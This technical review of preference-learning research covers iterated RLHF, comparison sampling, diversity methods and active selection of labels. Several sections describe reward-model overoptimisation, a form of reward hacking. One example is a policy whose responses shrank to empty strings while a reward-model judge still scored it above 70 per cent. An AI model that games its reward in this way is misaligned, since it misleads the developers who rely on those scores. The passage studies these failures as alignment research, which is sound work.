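At the start of each round, developers have old comparisons, old reward models and a policy that may already have overoptimised. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared several ways of handling each. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds against reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels, and each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Nearly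 all the results are averages over eight runs.

| Choice | Options compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison data | Newest round only; a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round; everything pooled | Pooling did best, and sampling did slightly better than using the newest round |
| Reward model | Newest; mean score of all; lowest score of any; one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small reward models; the mean and the lowest score improved greatly with larger ones |
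| Starting policy | The original fine-tuned model; the previous round's policy; a point between the previous round's starting and final parameters | Restarting from the original model was most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at those divergences, no matter how Wolf and colleagues combined the data. The improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained under every combination of choices.

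Pooling also gave the reward model four times as much data as the other two options by the fourth round, so its advantage doesn't show that old comparisons are as useful as new ones. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and the other two options in Wolf and colleagues' study never used more than 1,000. Sampling and using only the newest round can be compared more fairly, because both used the same amount of data. By the end, about three-quarters of the sample came from earlier rounds, and sampling still did slightly better than using only the newest round.

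Old comparisons probably stay useful because the policy restarts from the original fine-tuned model each round. At the start of a round, it writes the kinds of responses that raters compared in the first round, so those comparisons are relevant again for part of its training.

In Wolf and colleagues' study, combining reward models was less effective than pooling data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) had proposed ensembles as a remedy when there is only one round of collection. Wolf and colleagues combined models trained on data from different rounds. With 70 million parameters, taking the mean of the models' scores was no better than using the newest model alone. With 160 million, taking either the mean or the lowest score performed almost as well as pooling by the fourth round. Using several reward models also takes more memory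 and computation during policy training.

Continuing from the previous round's policy worked worst. The mean gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, which Wolf and colleagues attribute to the policy losing randomness during prolonged training. When each round started from parameters between the previous round's initial and final values, results improved steadily on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

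This also limits the use of Gao and colleagues' formula for k rounds, which assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped. That approach failed here. The shrinking improvements match the formula's log k term, but the most reliable approach returned to the starting point each round, so the distances didn't accumulate as the formula requires.

### PILAF's sampling rule

In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) argue that drawing both responses from the current policy gives some pairs too little influence on training, and they propose a different way to generate fresh pairs.

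They explain the method using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats

r(y) = τ log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

as the policy's implicit reward and fits it to raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. A response that has become twice as probable as it was under the reference policy therefore has an implicit reward of 0.69τ.

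Half of PILAF's pairs consist of two ordinary responses from the current policy. For the other half, one response comes from an optimistic version, π⁺, and one from a conservative version, π⁻. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by giving every possible token a score called a logit. If h is the current policy's logit and h_ref is the reference policy's, the two versions use

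π⁺: (1 + τ)h − τh_ref

π⁻: (1 − τ)h + τh_ref

The optimistic version, π⁺, moves the policy further in the direction training has already taken it, and the conservative version, π⁻, moves it partway back. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and training has raised the probability of the first from 0.25 to 0.50. With τ = 0.1, π⁺ gives the first token a probability of 0.53 and π⁻ gives it 0.47. These changes are small for one token but can add up over a long response.

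The argument for this rule concerns how strongly each pair affects training. Let Δ be the difference in implicit reward between two responses and Δ* the true difference. DPO adjusts the policy in proportion to σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function. To raise the true reward minus the KL penalty as fast as possible, the adjustment should be proportional to Δ* − Δ instead. When the two differences are close,

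σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ) ≈ σ′(Δ)(Δ* − Δ)

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. The slope is 0.25 at Δ = 0 but only 0.045 at Δ = 3. Pairs that the policy already ranks confidently therefore have too little influence, even if it has misjudged how much better one response is.

The exact version of the rule compensates by generating such pairs more often. Compared with ordinary sampling, it produces a pair in proportion to 1 + (e^Δ + e^−Δ)/2, which is 2 at Δ = 0 and 11.07 at Δ = 3. Multiplying this factor by the slope gives 0.5 for any Δ. Training on comparisons then follows the true objective, apart from an error that is small when the policy's implicit reward is nearly right. The practical version only approximates this cancellation, because it works token by token and always splits the pairs evenly.

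PILAF tends to generate pairs with Δ far from zero, unlike predictive entropy, which favours pairs with Δ near zero. If the implicit reward is roughly correct, raters should find PILAF's additional pairs easier to judge. But in the first round, PILAF is identical to ordinary sampling because the current and reference policies are the same.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested the rule on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts from Anthropic's public dataset. An 8-billion-parameter reward model simulated the raters. It picked the preferred response at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it made errors on close pairs. The iterative experiment collected new comparisons once per pass through the prompts, and the online one at every training step. All methods started from the same partly trained policy. The objective in the table is the simulated true reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence.

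| Sampling method | Iterative: reward | KL | Objective | Online: reward | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| One current, one reference | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

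PILAF reached the highest reward and the best objective in both experiments. (The online objective for the method that pairs one current response with one reference response should be −8.07 according to the other two figures, but that method would still come last.) In the iterative experiment, PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40 per cent fewer labels and less computation. Its reward advantage over ordinary sampling was much smaller in the online experiment, at 0.08, and its better objective there came mainly from a lower KL divergence. The published averages don't include a measure of variation between runs.

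Generating a pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, because half the pairs need both models to run. The extra computation is reasonable when people supply the labels, since their time usually costs more. However, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues left tests with human raters to future work, so the experiments don't show whether people find the pairs easier to compare.

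### When a policy keeps writing the same answer

PILAF and ordinary sampling both rely on the current policy to write two different responses, but training makes this less likely. This loss of variety is called preference collapse, which *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) defines as convergence on narrow kinds of behaviour that neglect part of what people prefer. Preference collapse can happen to a single language model, unlike consensus collapse, which happens to a population of candidates.

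*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the loss of variety in a policy's responses to the training objective. Without a KL penalty, a policy can achieve the maximum reward by always giving one top-scoring response, even if others are equally good. The penalty preserves some variety, depending on its strength. Suppose two responses start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.5. If the penalty's weight, τ, is 1, the better response ends up with a probability of 0.62. If τ is 0.1, its probability is 0.993, and almost 99 per cent of pairs drawn from the policy contain the same response twice. A stronger penalty would prevent this, but it would also keep the policy closer to the reference model, which people like less.

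Training on fresh responses can further reduce the variety of a language model's output. Lanchantin and colleagues found that models trained with DPO lost more variety when they used newly generated responses than when they used a fixed set. As a model's responses become more alike, the data for its next update also becomes less varied.

Near-duplicates can also distort the reward, because the best-fitting scores depend on how often each pair appears. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a Bradley–Terry reward model with unlimited data and unrestricted scores ranks each response by its average chance of beating the other responses in the sample.

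For example, suppose that raters with different tastes prefer response A to B 60 per cent of the time, B to C 90 per cent and A to C 55 per cent. If the three responses are equally common, and each ties with its own copies, B has the highest average win rate at 0.60, and A has 0.55. If C then falls to 10 per cent of the sample, A and B rise to 45 per cent each, and the raters' preferences stay the same, A still has 0.55 but B drops to 0.495, so the reward model now ranks A first.

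### Training for variety

DivPO, a method by Lanchantin and colleagues, changes which responses the policy learns from. For each prompt, it generates a pool of responses and scores them with a reward model or a fixed rule. For example, if the scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 20 per cent, responses scoring at least 8 count as good and those scoring at most 2 count as bad. DivPO pairs the most unusual good response with the least unusual bad one and uses the DPO loss to train the policy to prefer the good one. It measures how unusual a response is by its probability under the model, by how rare its words are, or by another language model's judgement.

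Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Before further training, the model named more than 10 per cent of the people Astrid. The researchers then generated 10,000 people with each trained model and counted the distinct names, cities and occupations. Online DivPO produced up to 30 per cent more variety than the original model and up to 46 per cent more than online DPO, without reducing quality as measured by a separate reward model. In a story-writing task, variety rose by 75 per cent.

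DivPO is meant to make the output more varied for users, not to improve questions for raters. A program has already determined which response in each training pair is better, so the pairs are not queries. Lanchantin and colleagues measured the variety and quality of the output, but not whether people could compare two responses from the trained model more reliably.

Raters may have little reason to prefer one invented name or city to another, as with the mirror-image paths in 2D Navigation. Queries would be more informative if the model varied how directly it answered or how much it explained.

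Guo and colleagues' method, EvoPref, instead keeps a population of adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. The experiments evolved 32 adapters for Mistral 7B. In every generation, the program scored each adapter for helpfulness with a reward model, for harmlessness with a safety classifier, and for honesty with 100 factual questions. It favoured adapters that no other adapter beat on all three scores, and among those, the ones whose scores were furthest from their neighbours'. It then made new adapters by adding random changes to existing ones and sometimes averaging two of them.

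Like the search in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, EvoPref keeps an archive with one solution per occupied cell. Its cells form a 10 × 10 × 10 grid of possible scores. Whenever EvoPref averages two adapters, one of them comes from the archive.

Over 30 runs, EvoPref covered a median of 82.5 per cent of the kinds of preference that Guo and colleagues counted, compared with 70.0 per cent for ORPO, a method that trains one model directly on comparisons. EvoPref's collapse rate was 11.0 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent for ORPO. Quality on a standard benchmark was nearly the same, at 75.5 per cent for EvoPref and 75.0 per cent for ORPO. A collection of adapters should cover more than a single model, so part of EvoPref's advantage comes from having more than one adapter.

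Guo and colleagues also offer a formula that they say predicts coverage of about 80 per cent, close to what they observed:

coverage ≥ 1 − exp(−μT / (gᵐc))

But with their values of μ = 32 adapters, T = 50 generations, gᵐ = 1,000 cells and c = 4, the exponent is −0.4 and the formula gives only 33 per cent. The experimental results may still be right, but the theory doesn't explain them.

EvoPref wasn't designed for rater queries either. Automatic scorers guided its search, and its evaluation measured coverage, collapse and benchmark quality, not how informative people's comparisons would be. A developer could take the two responses in a query from different adapters, much as PB² compares different policies. But the archive separates adapters only by their three scores, so two adapters with similar scores would compete for the same cell even if their responses differed greatly in style, and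 raters would never see those responses side by side.

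## Selecting language-model comparisons for labelling

Whether the responses come from one policy or from several adapters, sampling produces far more pairs than people can label. In each round of their experiments, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, drew 500 prompts with ten responses to each. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so each round had 22,500 pairs, of which between 125 and 1,000 were labelled. The program has to choose which prompts to use and which two responses to show for each.

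The selection method also has to choose many pairs at once, because raters work in parallel and retraining a large model after every label would take too long.

### How a batch fills with repeats

The simplest method is to compute the information gain of each pair separately and select the pairs with the highest scores. But if the reward model's prediction for one pair is uncertain, its predictions for similar pairs are usually uncertain for the same reason, so they all score highly and enter the batch together.

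Suppose the responses are summaries of forum posts, and the reward model doesn't know whether raters want a summary to mention the poster's age. Under one plausible reward, mentioning it adds 3 points, and under another, equally probable one, it costs 3 points. As calculated earlier, one answer about such a pair carries 0.50 nats. A second pair that raises the same question has the same score beforehand, but it adds only 0.11 nats once the program has the first answer. A hundred such pairs could not provide more than 0.69 nats in total, because they all settle the same two-way question. A pair about an unrelated uncertainty of the same size would still have added 0.50. (These figures follow from the definition of information gain and don't come from the cited papers.)

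These queries resemble each other, though the two summaries in each pair may be easy to tell apart. This is a different problem from a single query whose two summaries are nearly identical.

Computing the information in a whole batch jointly could avoid repeats, but a batch of 20 pairs already has more than a million possible combinations of answers. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, consider even the greedy approximations impractical at this scale. Their pool held about 14,000 distinct prompts, with an average of six or seven pairs each. When they scored pairs separately and chose them by information gain alone, only about 70 per cent of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

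### BAL-PM and variety among prompts

Melo and colleagues' method, BAL-PM, adds a second term to the score that favours prompts unlike those already chosen. It represents each prompt by the numbers in the last layer of a language model, so that similar prompts lie close together. For a prompt x with responses y₁ and y₂, the score is

U(x, y₁, y₂) + β [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d]

U is the information gain, which an ensemble of small networks estimates from the language model's output. The term weighted by β estimates how much a prompt x would add to the entropy of the chosen prompts, a measure of how widely they are spread. In this term, D(x) is twice the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour among all the prompts, so it is large for an unusual prompt. n(x) is the number of chosen prompts within a distance of D(x)/2 from x, d is the number of dimensions, and ψ is the digamma function,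 which grows roughly like a logarithm.

After each choice, the program updates only the counts, which takes very little computation. The first nearby choice lowers a prompt's bracket by 1/d, the second by 1/(2d) and the third by 1/(3d). U stays the same until the whole batch is labelled, when the program retrains the ensemble from scratch.

Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on summaries of Reddit posts, using comparisons that people had made for an OpenAI project in 2020. BAL-PM received a person's recorded answer only for the pairs it selected. It needed 33 per cent fewer labels than random choice to predict people's answers equally well on unseen Reddit posts, and 68 per cent fewer on news articles, which it had not trained on. It also did better than three methods that add randomness to information gain. Selecting pairs by information gain alone did no better than random choice on Reddit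 posts, although it helped on news articles.

Most of BAL-PM's advantage on Reddit depended on the term that adds variety among prompts, though removing either term made the method worse. The variety term uses only the prompts, so it doesn't measure whether the two responses to a prompt differ in a useful way. It may also favour nonsensical prompts, which the language model can register as unusual.

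Of the main experiments here, only these used human labels. They measured how well the reward model predicted choices, but didn't train a policy against it.

### Optimal design on reward-model features

Shen and colleagues apply D-optimal design, the Fisher-information rule described earlier, to whole batches. Their reward model is a small network that takes in a language model's representation of a prompt and response. Its last layer computes a weighted sum of features, so they can treat those features as fixed and use the formula for a linear reward. A batch's score is the determinant of the sum of p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ over its pairs, with p and Δ as before. In the past-aware version, the sum also includes pairs that are already labelled.

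The determinant penalises redundant pairs. Suppose there are two features and p is 0.5 for every pair. If both pairs in a batch differ only in the first feature, by 1, the determinant is zero, because the answers provide no information about the second. If one pair differs only in the first feature and the other only in the second, each by 1, the determinant is 0.0625.

Finding the best batch means comparing an enormous number of combinations, so Shen and colleagues use a shortcut. They start by treating every candidate as part of the batch. For each pair, they calculate how much the determinant would change if that pair had slightly less weight, then keep the pairs with the largest effect. This amounts to scoring each pair by p(1 − p)ΔᵀF⁻¹Δ, where F is the sum over all the candidates.

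The shortcut weakens the protection against repeats. Suppose, in an example that isn't from the paper, that the responses in ten candidate pairs differ only in the first feature and those in two other pairs differ only in the second, all by the same amount. The ten pairs score 0.1 each and the two score 0.5 each, so a batch of two would contain both pairs that differ in the second feature and none that differ in the first. The paper also suggests drawing pairs at random in proportion to their scores, which would make this less likely.

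The experiments used three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and Anthropic's public prompts on helpfulness and harmlessness. Larger reward models supplied the labels. Among eight methods, including predictive entropy and a joint form of information gain, the two D-optimal versions gave the most accurate and stable results. Shen and colleagues report this as learning curves, not as a percentage of labels saved. Their method worked better with smaller batches, perhaps partly because the program corrected for repeats more often. Retraining the small network on 10,000 answers took a few minutes.

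All the methods also learned faster when the program could compare responses to different prompts. A reward model can easily score an answer about cooking against one about tax law, but a person may not know what such a comparison means, and nobody made one in the experiments.

The method assumes that the last layer's features are already good and barely change when new labels arrive. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers haven't fully studied how well such local approximations work for deep reward models.

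### ActiveDPO

Both methods choose labels for a separate reward model. In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice should depend on the language model being trained, since different models need different data. They trained two versions of Gemma-2B on different examples, then gave both the same three sets of comparisons. One set produced the highest win rate for the second version and the lowest for the first.

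ActiveDPO therefore uses the policy's own implicit reward, as DPO does. For each response, it computes the gradient g of that reward, which describes how changing the model's parameters would change the response's score. The score of a pair is

√[(g₁ − g₂)ᵀ V⁻¹ (g₁ − g₂)]

where V is a running sum of (g₁ − g₂)(g₁ − g₂)ᵀ over the pairs chosen so far. A high score means that the pair would affect the model in a direction that the earlier pairs did not cover. Unlike the D-optimal rule, the score leaves out p(1 − p), so it doesn't matter how confidently the model predicts the answer.

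The program updates V after every choice, even within a batch. Suppose V starts as the identity matrix and a pair's gradient difference has length 1. The pair's squared score is 1. After the program chooses it, an exact copy has a squared score of 0.5, and if the program chooses that copy too, the next one has 0.33. A pair whose gradient difference has length 1 but is perpendicular to the first still has a squared score of 1.

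A full gradient has one entry per model parameter, so the program computes it only for a small set of added weights and compresses the result to 8,192 numbers. It also scales the gradients to the same norm, because the norm otherwise depends on the length of the response. The paper contradicts itself on whether the rule favours short or long responses without this scaling. The theoretical guarantee behind the score covers very wide, fully connected networks, and Lin, Verma and colleagues argue that it extends to language models.

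Lin, Verma and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on Reddit summaries and long answers to questions, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They compared it with random choice, a method that assumes a linear reward, and APLP, which combines the model's uncertainty about a prompt with the difference in implicit reward between two responses. In each round, the current policy wrote three new responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the program chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs for labelling.

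ActiveDPO's responses generally earned the highest average reward for the same number of labels, though on Reddit summaries with Llama-2-7B the methods ended up with similar rewards. APLP did well with Gemma-2B but did worse than random choice with Llama-2-7B. The linear method was also at a disadvantage because it didn't get new responses from the updated policy.

People had not compared the new responses, so a reward model trained on earlier human answers labelled them. The same reward model also evaluated the final policies. The results therefore show that ActiveDPO learns that model's preferences efficiently, and some of its lead could come from exploiting the model's errors.

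### Asking only when the model is unsure

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) decide whether each pair is worth querying, rather than ranking a pool. They propose one algorithm that they can analyse mathematically and another for use with language models.

The theoretical algorithm, APPO, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For each prompt, it picks one response at random and pairs it with the response that could plausibly beat it by the most. It then measures how far the feature difference between the two lies outside what earlier queries covered. If this is below a threshold, APPO skips the query and leaves the policy unchanged. Otherwise, it redraws the second response from the current policy, asks the rater which of the two is better, and raises the probability of responses that look better under an optimistic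 estimate of the reward.

Let d be the number of features, and let Δ be the smallest non-zero gap in reward between the best response to any prompt and another response to it. Ji and colleagues prove that, with high probability and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of d²/Δ and the number of queries is at most of the order of d²/Δ². Neither bound grows with the length of training, so the program eventually stops requesting labels and stops making mistakes that add to the regret.

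The gap makes these guarantees hard to apply to language models. A model can write thousands of answers that are almost as good as the best one. If the smallest gap is 0.01, the factor 1/Δ² is 10,000. The algorithm also has to know the gap in advance to set its threshold.

The practical method, ADPO, measures uncertainty by the difference in implicit reward between two responses. If the difference is below a threshold, a rater labels the pair. If it is larger, the model trains on its own prediction as though it were a rater's label. The published formula reverses the inequality, but only the direction given here fits the explanation and the query counts. *CoAct* (2026) also combines the model's own labels with labels for actively chosen pairs.

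Ji and colleagues tested ADPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with a set of 62,000 comparisons, which they describe as human-labelled. But the same set was used to train Zephyr-7B-beta, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) lists Zephyr among the models that learned from comparisons scored by an AI judge. The table shows the average score over six benchmarks and the individual scores on two of them.

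| Training | Labels used | Average | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 60.10 |
| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 60.22 |
| DPO, earlier checkpoint | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 60.23 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 58.89 |
| ADPO without its own labels | 43,000 | 58.50 | 41.79 | 59.99 |

ADPO beat full DPO with about half the labels. But DPO, which doesn't select pairs, was already within 0.06 points of its own final score after 35,700 labels. When ADPO discarded the pairs the model was confident about, instead of using the model's predictions as their labels, it scored slightly below that DPO checkpoint, even with more labels. The improvement therefore came from training on the model's own predictions rather than from choosing uncertain pairs. All of it was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.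 On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averaged about 0.3 points below full DPO.

### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection against random choice in online DPO, where the current policy writes new responses at every step. The ICLR 2026 website lists the paper without indicating whether it belongs to the main conference or a workshop.

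The active method, APL, works in two stages. It first keeps the prompts for which the policy's responses have the lowest average log probability, meaning that its output is most uncertain. From these it takes the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. The second stage therefore selects pairs that the policy already ranks confidently, the opposite of what ADPO does. APL has no ensemble or other estimate of uncertainty about the reward.

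Oh and colleagues used four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and 10,000 examples for each of three tasks (harmlessness, helpfulness, and general instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset). The labels came from three reward models (DeBERTa, a weak one; Skywork, a strong one; and Beaver, which specialises in safety) or from three versions of GPT-5. The judge that supplied the labels then compared the trained policy's responses with those of the model before DPO. Oh and colleagues also measured the change in the policy's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether it had lost other abilities. The table shows selected results as means and standard deviations over three runs.

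| Task, model and judge | Win rate: random | Win rate: APL | Accuracy change: random | Accuracy change: APL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 79% ± 32 | 97% ± 0 | −12.4 ± 14.1 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, DeBERTa | 98% ± 1 | 97% ± 1 | −5.3 ± 1.5 | −2.1 ± 0.9 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 61% ± 3 | 62% ± 2 | +1.2 ± 0.1 | +0.3 ± 0.8 |
| Harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85% ± 1 | 66% ± 1 | +0.5 ± 0.3 | +0.7 ± 0.2 |
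| Helpfulness, Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 93% ± 3 | 72% ± 2 | −1.6 ± 4.7 | −0.4 ± 0.2 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 81% ± 2 | 44% ± 34 | +1.1 ± 0.6 | −9.4 ± 18.9 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5 | 55% ± 0 | 49% ± 1 | +0.1 ± 0.1 | +0.1 ± 0.0 |

Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. APL also took about 20 times as long per cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy, at 181 seconds compared with 9. The extra time matters when a reward model supplies the labels almost for free. If people had to compare 64 pairs of long answers, three more minutes of computing would matter little.

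Win rate was sometimes a poor measure of quality. With DeBERTa as the judge and random selection, Qwen3-1.7B won 98 per cent of harmlessness comparisons while its benchmark accuracy fell by 5 points. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 by step 300. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70 per cent. This is an extreme case of reward-model overoptimisation, and it also undermines labelling, because no selection rule can find an informative pair if every response is empty.

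APL preserved accuracy much better than random choice with Gemma-2B on harmlessness. Oh et al. suggest that APL may prevent collapses when a model is prone to them, but on UltraFeedback with Llama-3.2-3B and DeBERTa, accuracy dropped sharply with APL and not with random choice. The standard deviations show that only a few runs collapsed, so three runs per setting are too few to establish which method is less prone to collapse.

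### When a wide gap beats uncertainty

Melikidze and colleagues found a selection method that clearly beat random choice. They took responses from 30 language models of varied quality, had an AI judge compare one pair per prompt, and used the results to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on each kind of benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1.

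| Rule for choosing the pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two likely best responses | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Likely best with likely worst (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair produced a worse fine-tuned model than random choice did. It produced a slightly better reward model, but the difference of 0.019 falls just short of the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues consider meaningful. The two rules that favoured pairs with wide gaps in quality did best on both measures. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs.

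DRTS draws two sets of rewards from an ensemble and pairs the best response under one with the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one response would beat the other by the most if the reward model's errors all favoured that response. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a wide gap in quality gives DPO a cleaner signal than a choice between two strong responses. By contrast, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) treats near-ties as the most informative pairs because they are the most ambiguous. Near-ties may help locate fine distinctions in the reward, but a policy that still writes many poor responses can learn more from comparing a poor response with a good one.

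APL also selects pairs with wide gaps, but all its responses come from one policy. The gaps between them are probably much smaller than those between responses from 30 different models, and the policy's implicit reward may misjudge them. The source of the responses can therefore matter as much as the rule for selecting pairs, although using many models also means showing labellers responses that the current policy would not write.

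### Why the results conflict

Oh and colleagues suggest that random choice does well because fresh responses from the current policy are already relevant. Consistent with this, BAL-PM and the D-optimal rule succeeded with prepared pools. But ActiveDPO beat random choice on fresh responses, and plain information gain brought no benefit on the fixed Reddit pool. Repetition in the pool may matter more than its age. The Reddit pool has six or seven pairs per post, so a selection method can save labels just by not choosing the same post twice.

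Oh and colleagues also suggest that modern pretrained models need so little steering that almost any comparisons will do, though they had no weakly pretrained model to compare against and their largest model had 7 billion parameters. Lin, Verma and colleagues similarly observed that selection methods perform more alike on larger models. But Melikidze and colleagues found large differences between selection rules on an 8-billion-parameter model, and BAL-PM's savings stayed at 31 to 33 per cent when Melo and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter base model with ones of 70 and 140 billion. BAL-PM uses the base model only to supply features, so this last result applies to training reward models, not policies.

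Weak estimates of uncertainty explain part of the conflict. APL closely resembles APLP, which also did worse than random choice in one of Lin, Verma and colleagues' settings, so the two studies partly agree. They disagree about whether a better rule would help, and Oh and colleagues tested only one rule. Better estimates may not be enough, because Melikidze and colleagues measured uncertainty with an ensemble and still got worse policies when they used it to choose comparisons. A rule can identify comparisons on which the reward model's predictions are uncertain and still choose poor training data for the policy. BAL-PM and the D-optimal rule succeeded in tests of preference prediction, while the clearest failures came when researchers measured the policy.

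The source of the labels could also change which rule looks best. Rules that seek out close pairs have an advantage when the labels come from a reward model that always prefers the higher-scoring response, as they do with a perfect simulated teacher. Human labellers agree with one another 60 to 75 per cent of the time in this kind of work, according to rates cited by Melo and colleagues. None of the three 2026 language-model experiments described here had people label pairs as the program chose them. Zhou and Biyik ran a test with crowd workers that year, but it used simulated robots.

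One experiment could test these explanations by changing one factor at a time while keeping the prompts and the number of labels fixed. It should compare selection rules including random choice, random choice that never repeats a prompt, an uncertainty rule and a wide-gap rule. If BAL-PM did no better than random choice without repeats, its benefit would come from covering more prompts, not from measuring uncertainty. Running the uncertainty rule with both a single model and an ensemble would show how much the quality of the uncertainty estimate matters.

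The researchers would then repeat the comparison with a fixed pool and with fresh responses, and with an early and a late checkpoint from the same pretraining run. If the gap between rules closed only for the late checkpoint, that would support the explanation based on strong pretraining. People and a reward model would both label each selected pair, so that separate policies could be trained on each set of labels. People who hadn't supplied any training labels would compare the final policies without knowing which rule had produced them. The researchers would also test the reward models on new human choices, because a rule may improve a reward model's predictions without improving the policy.
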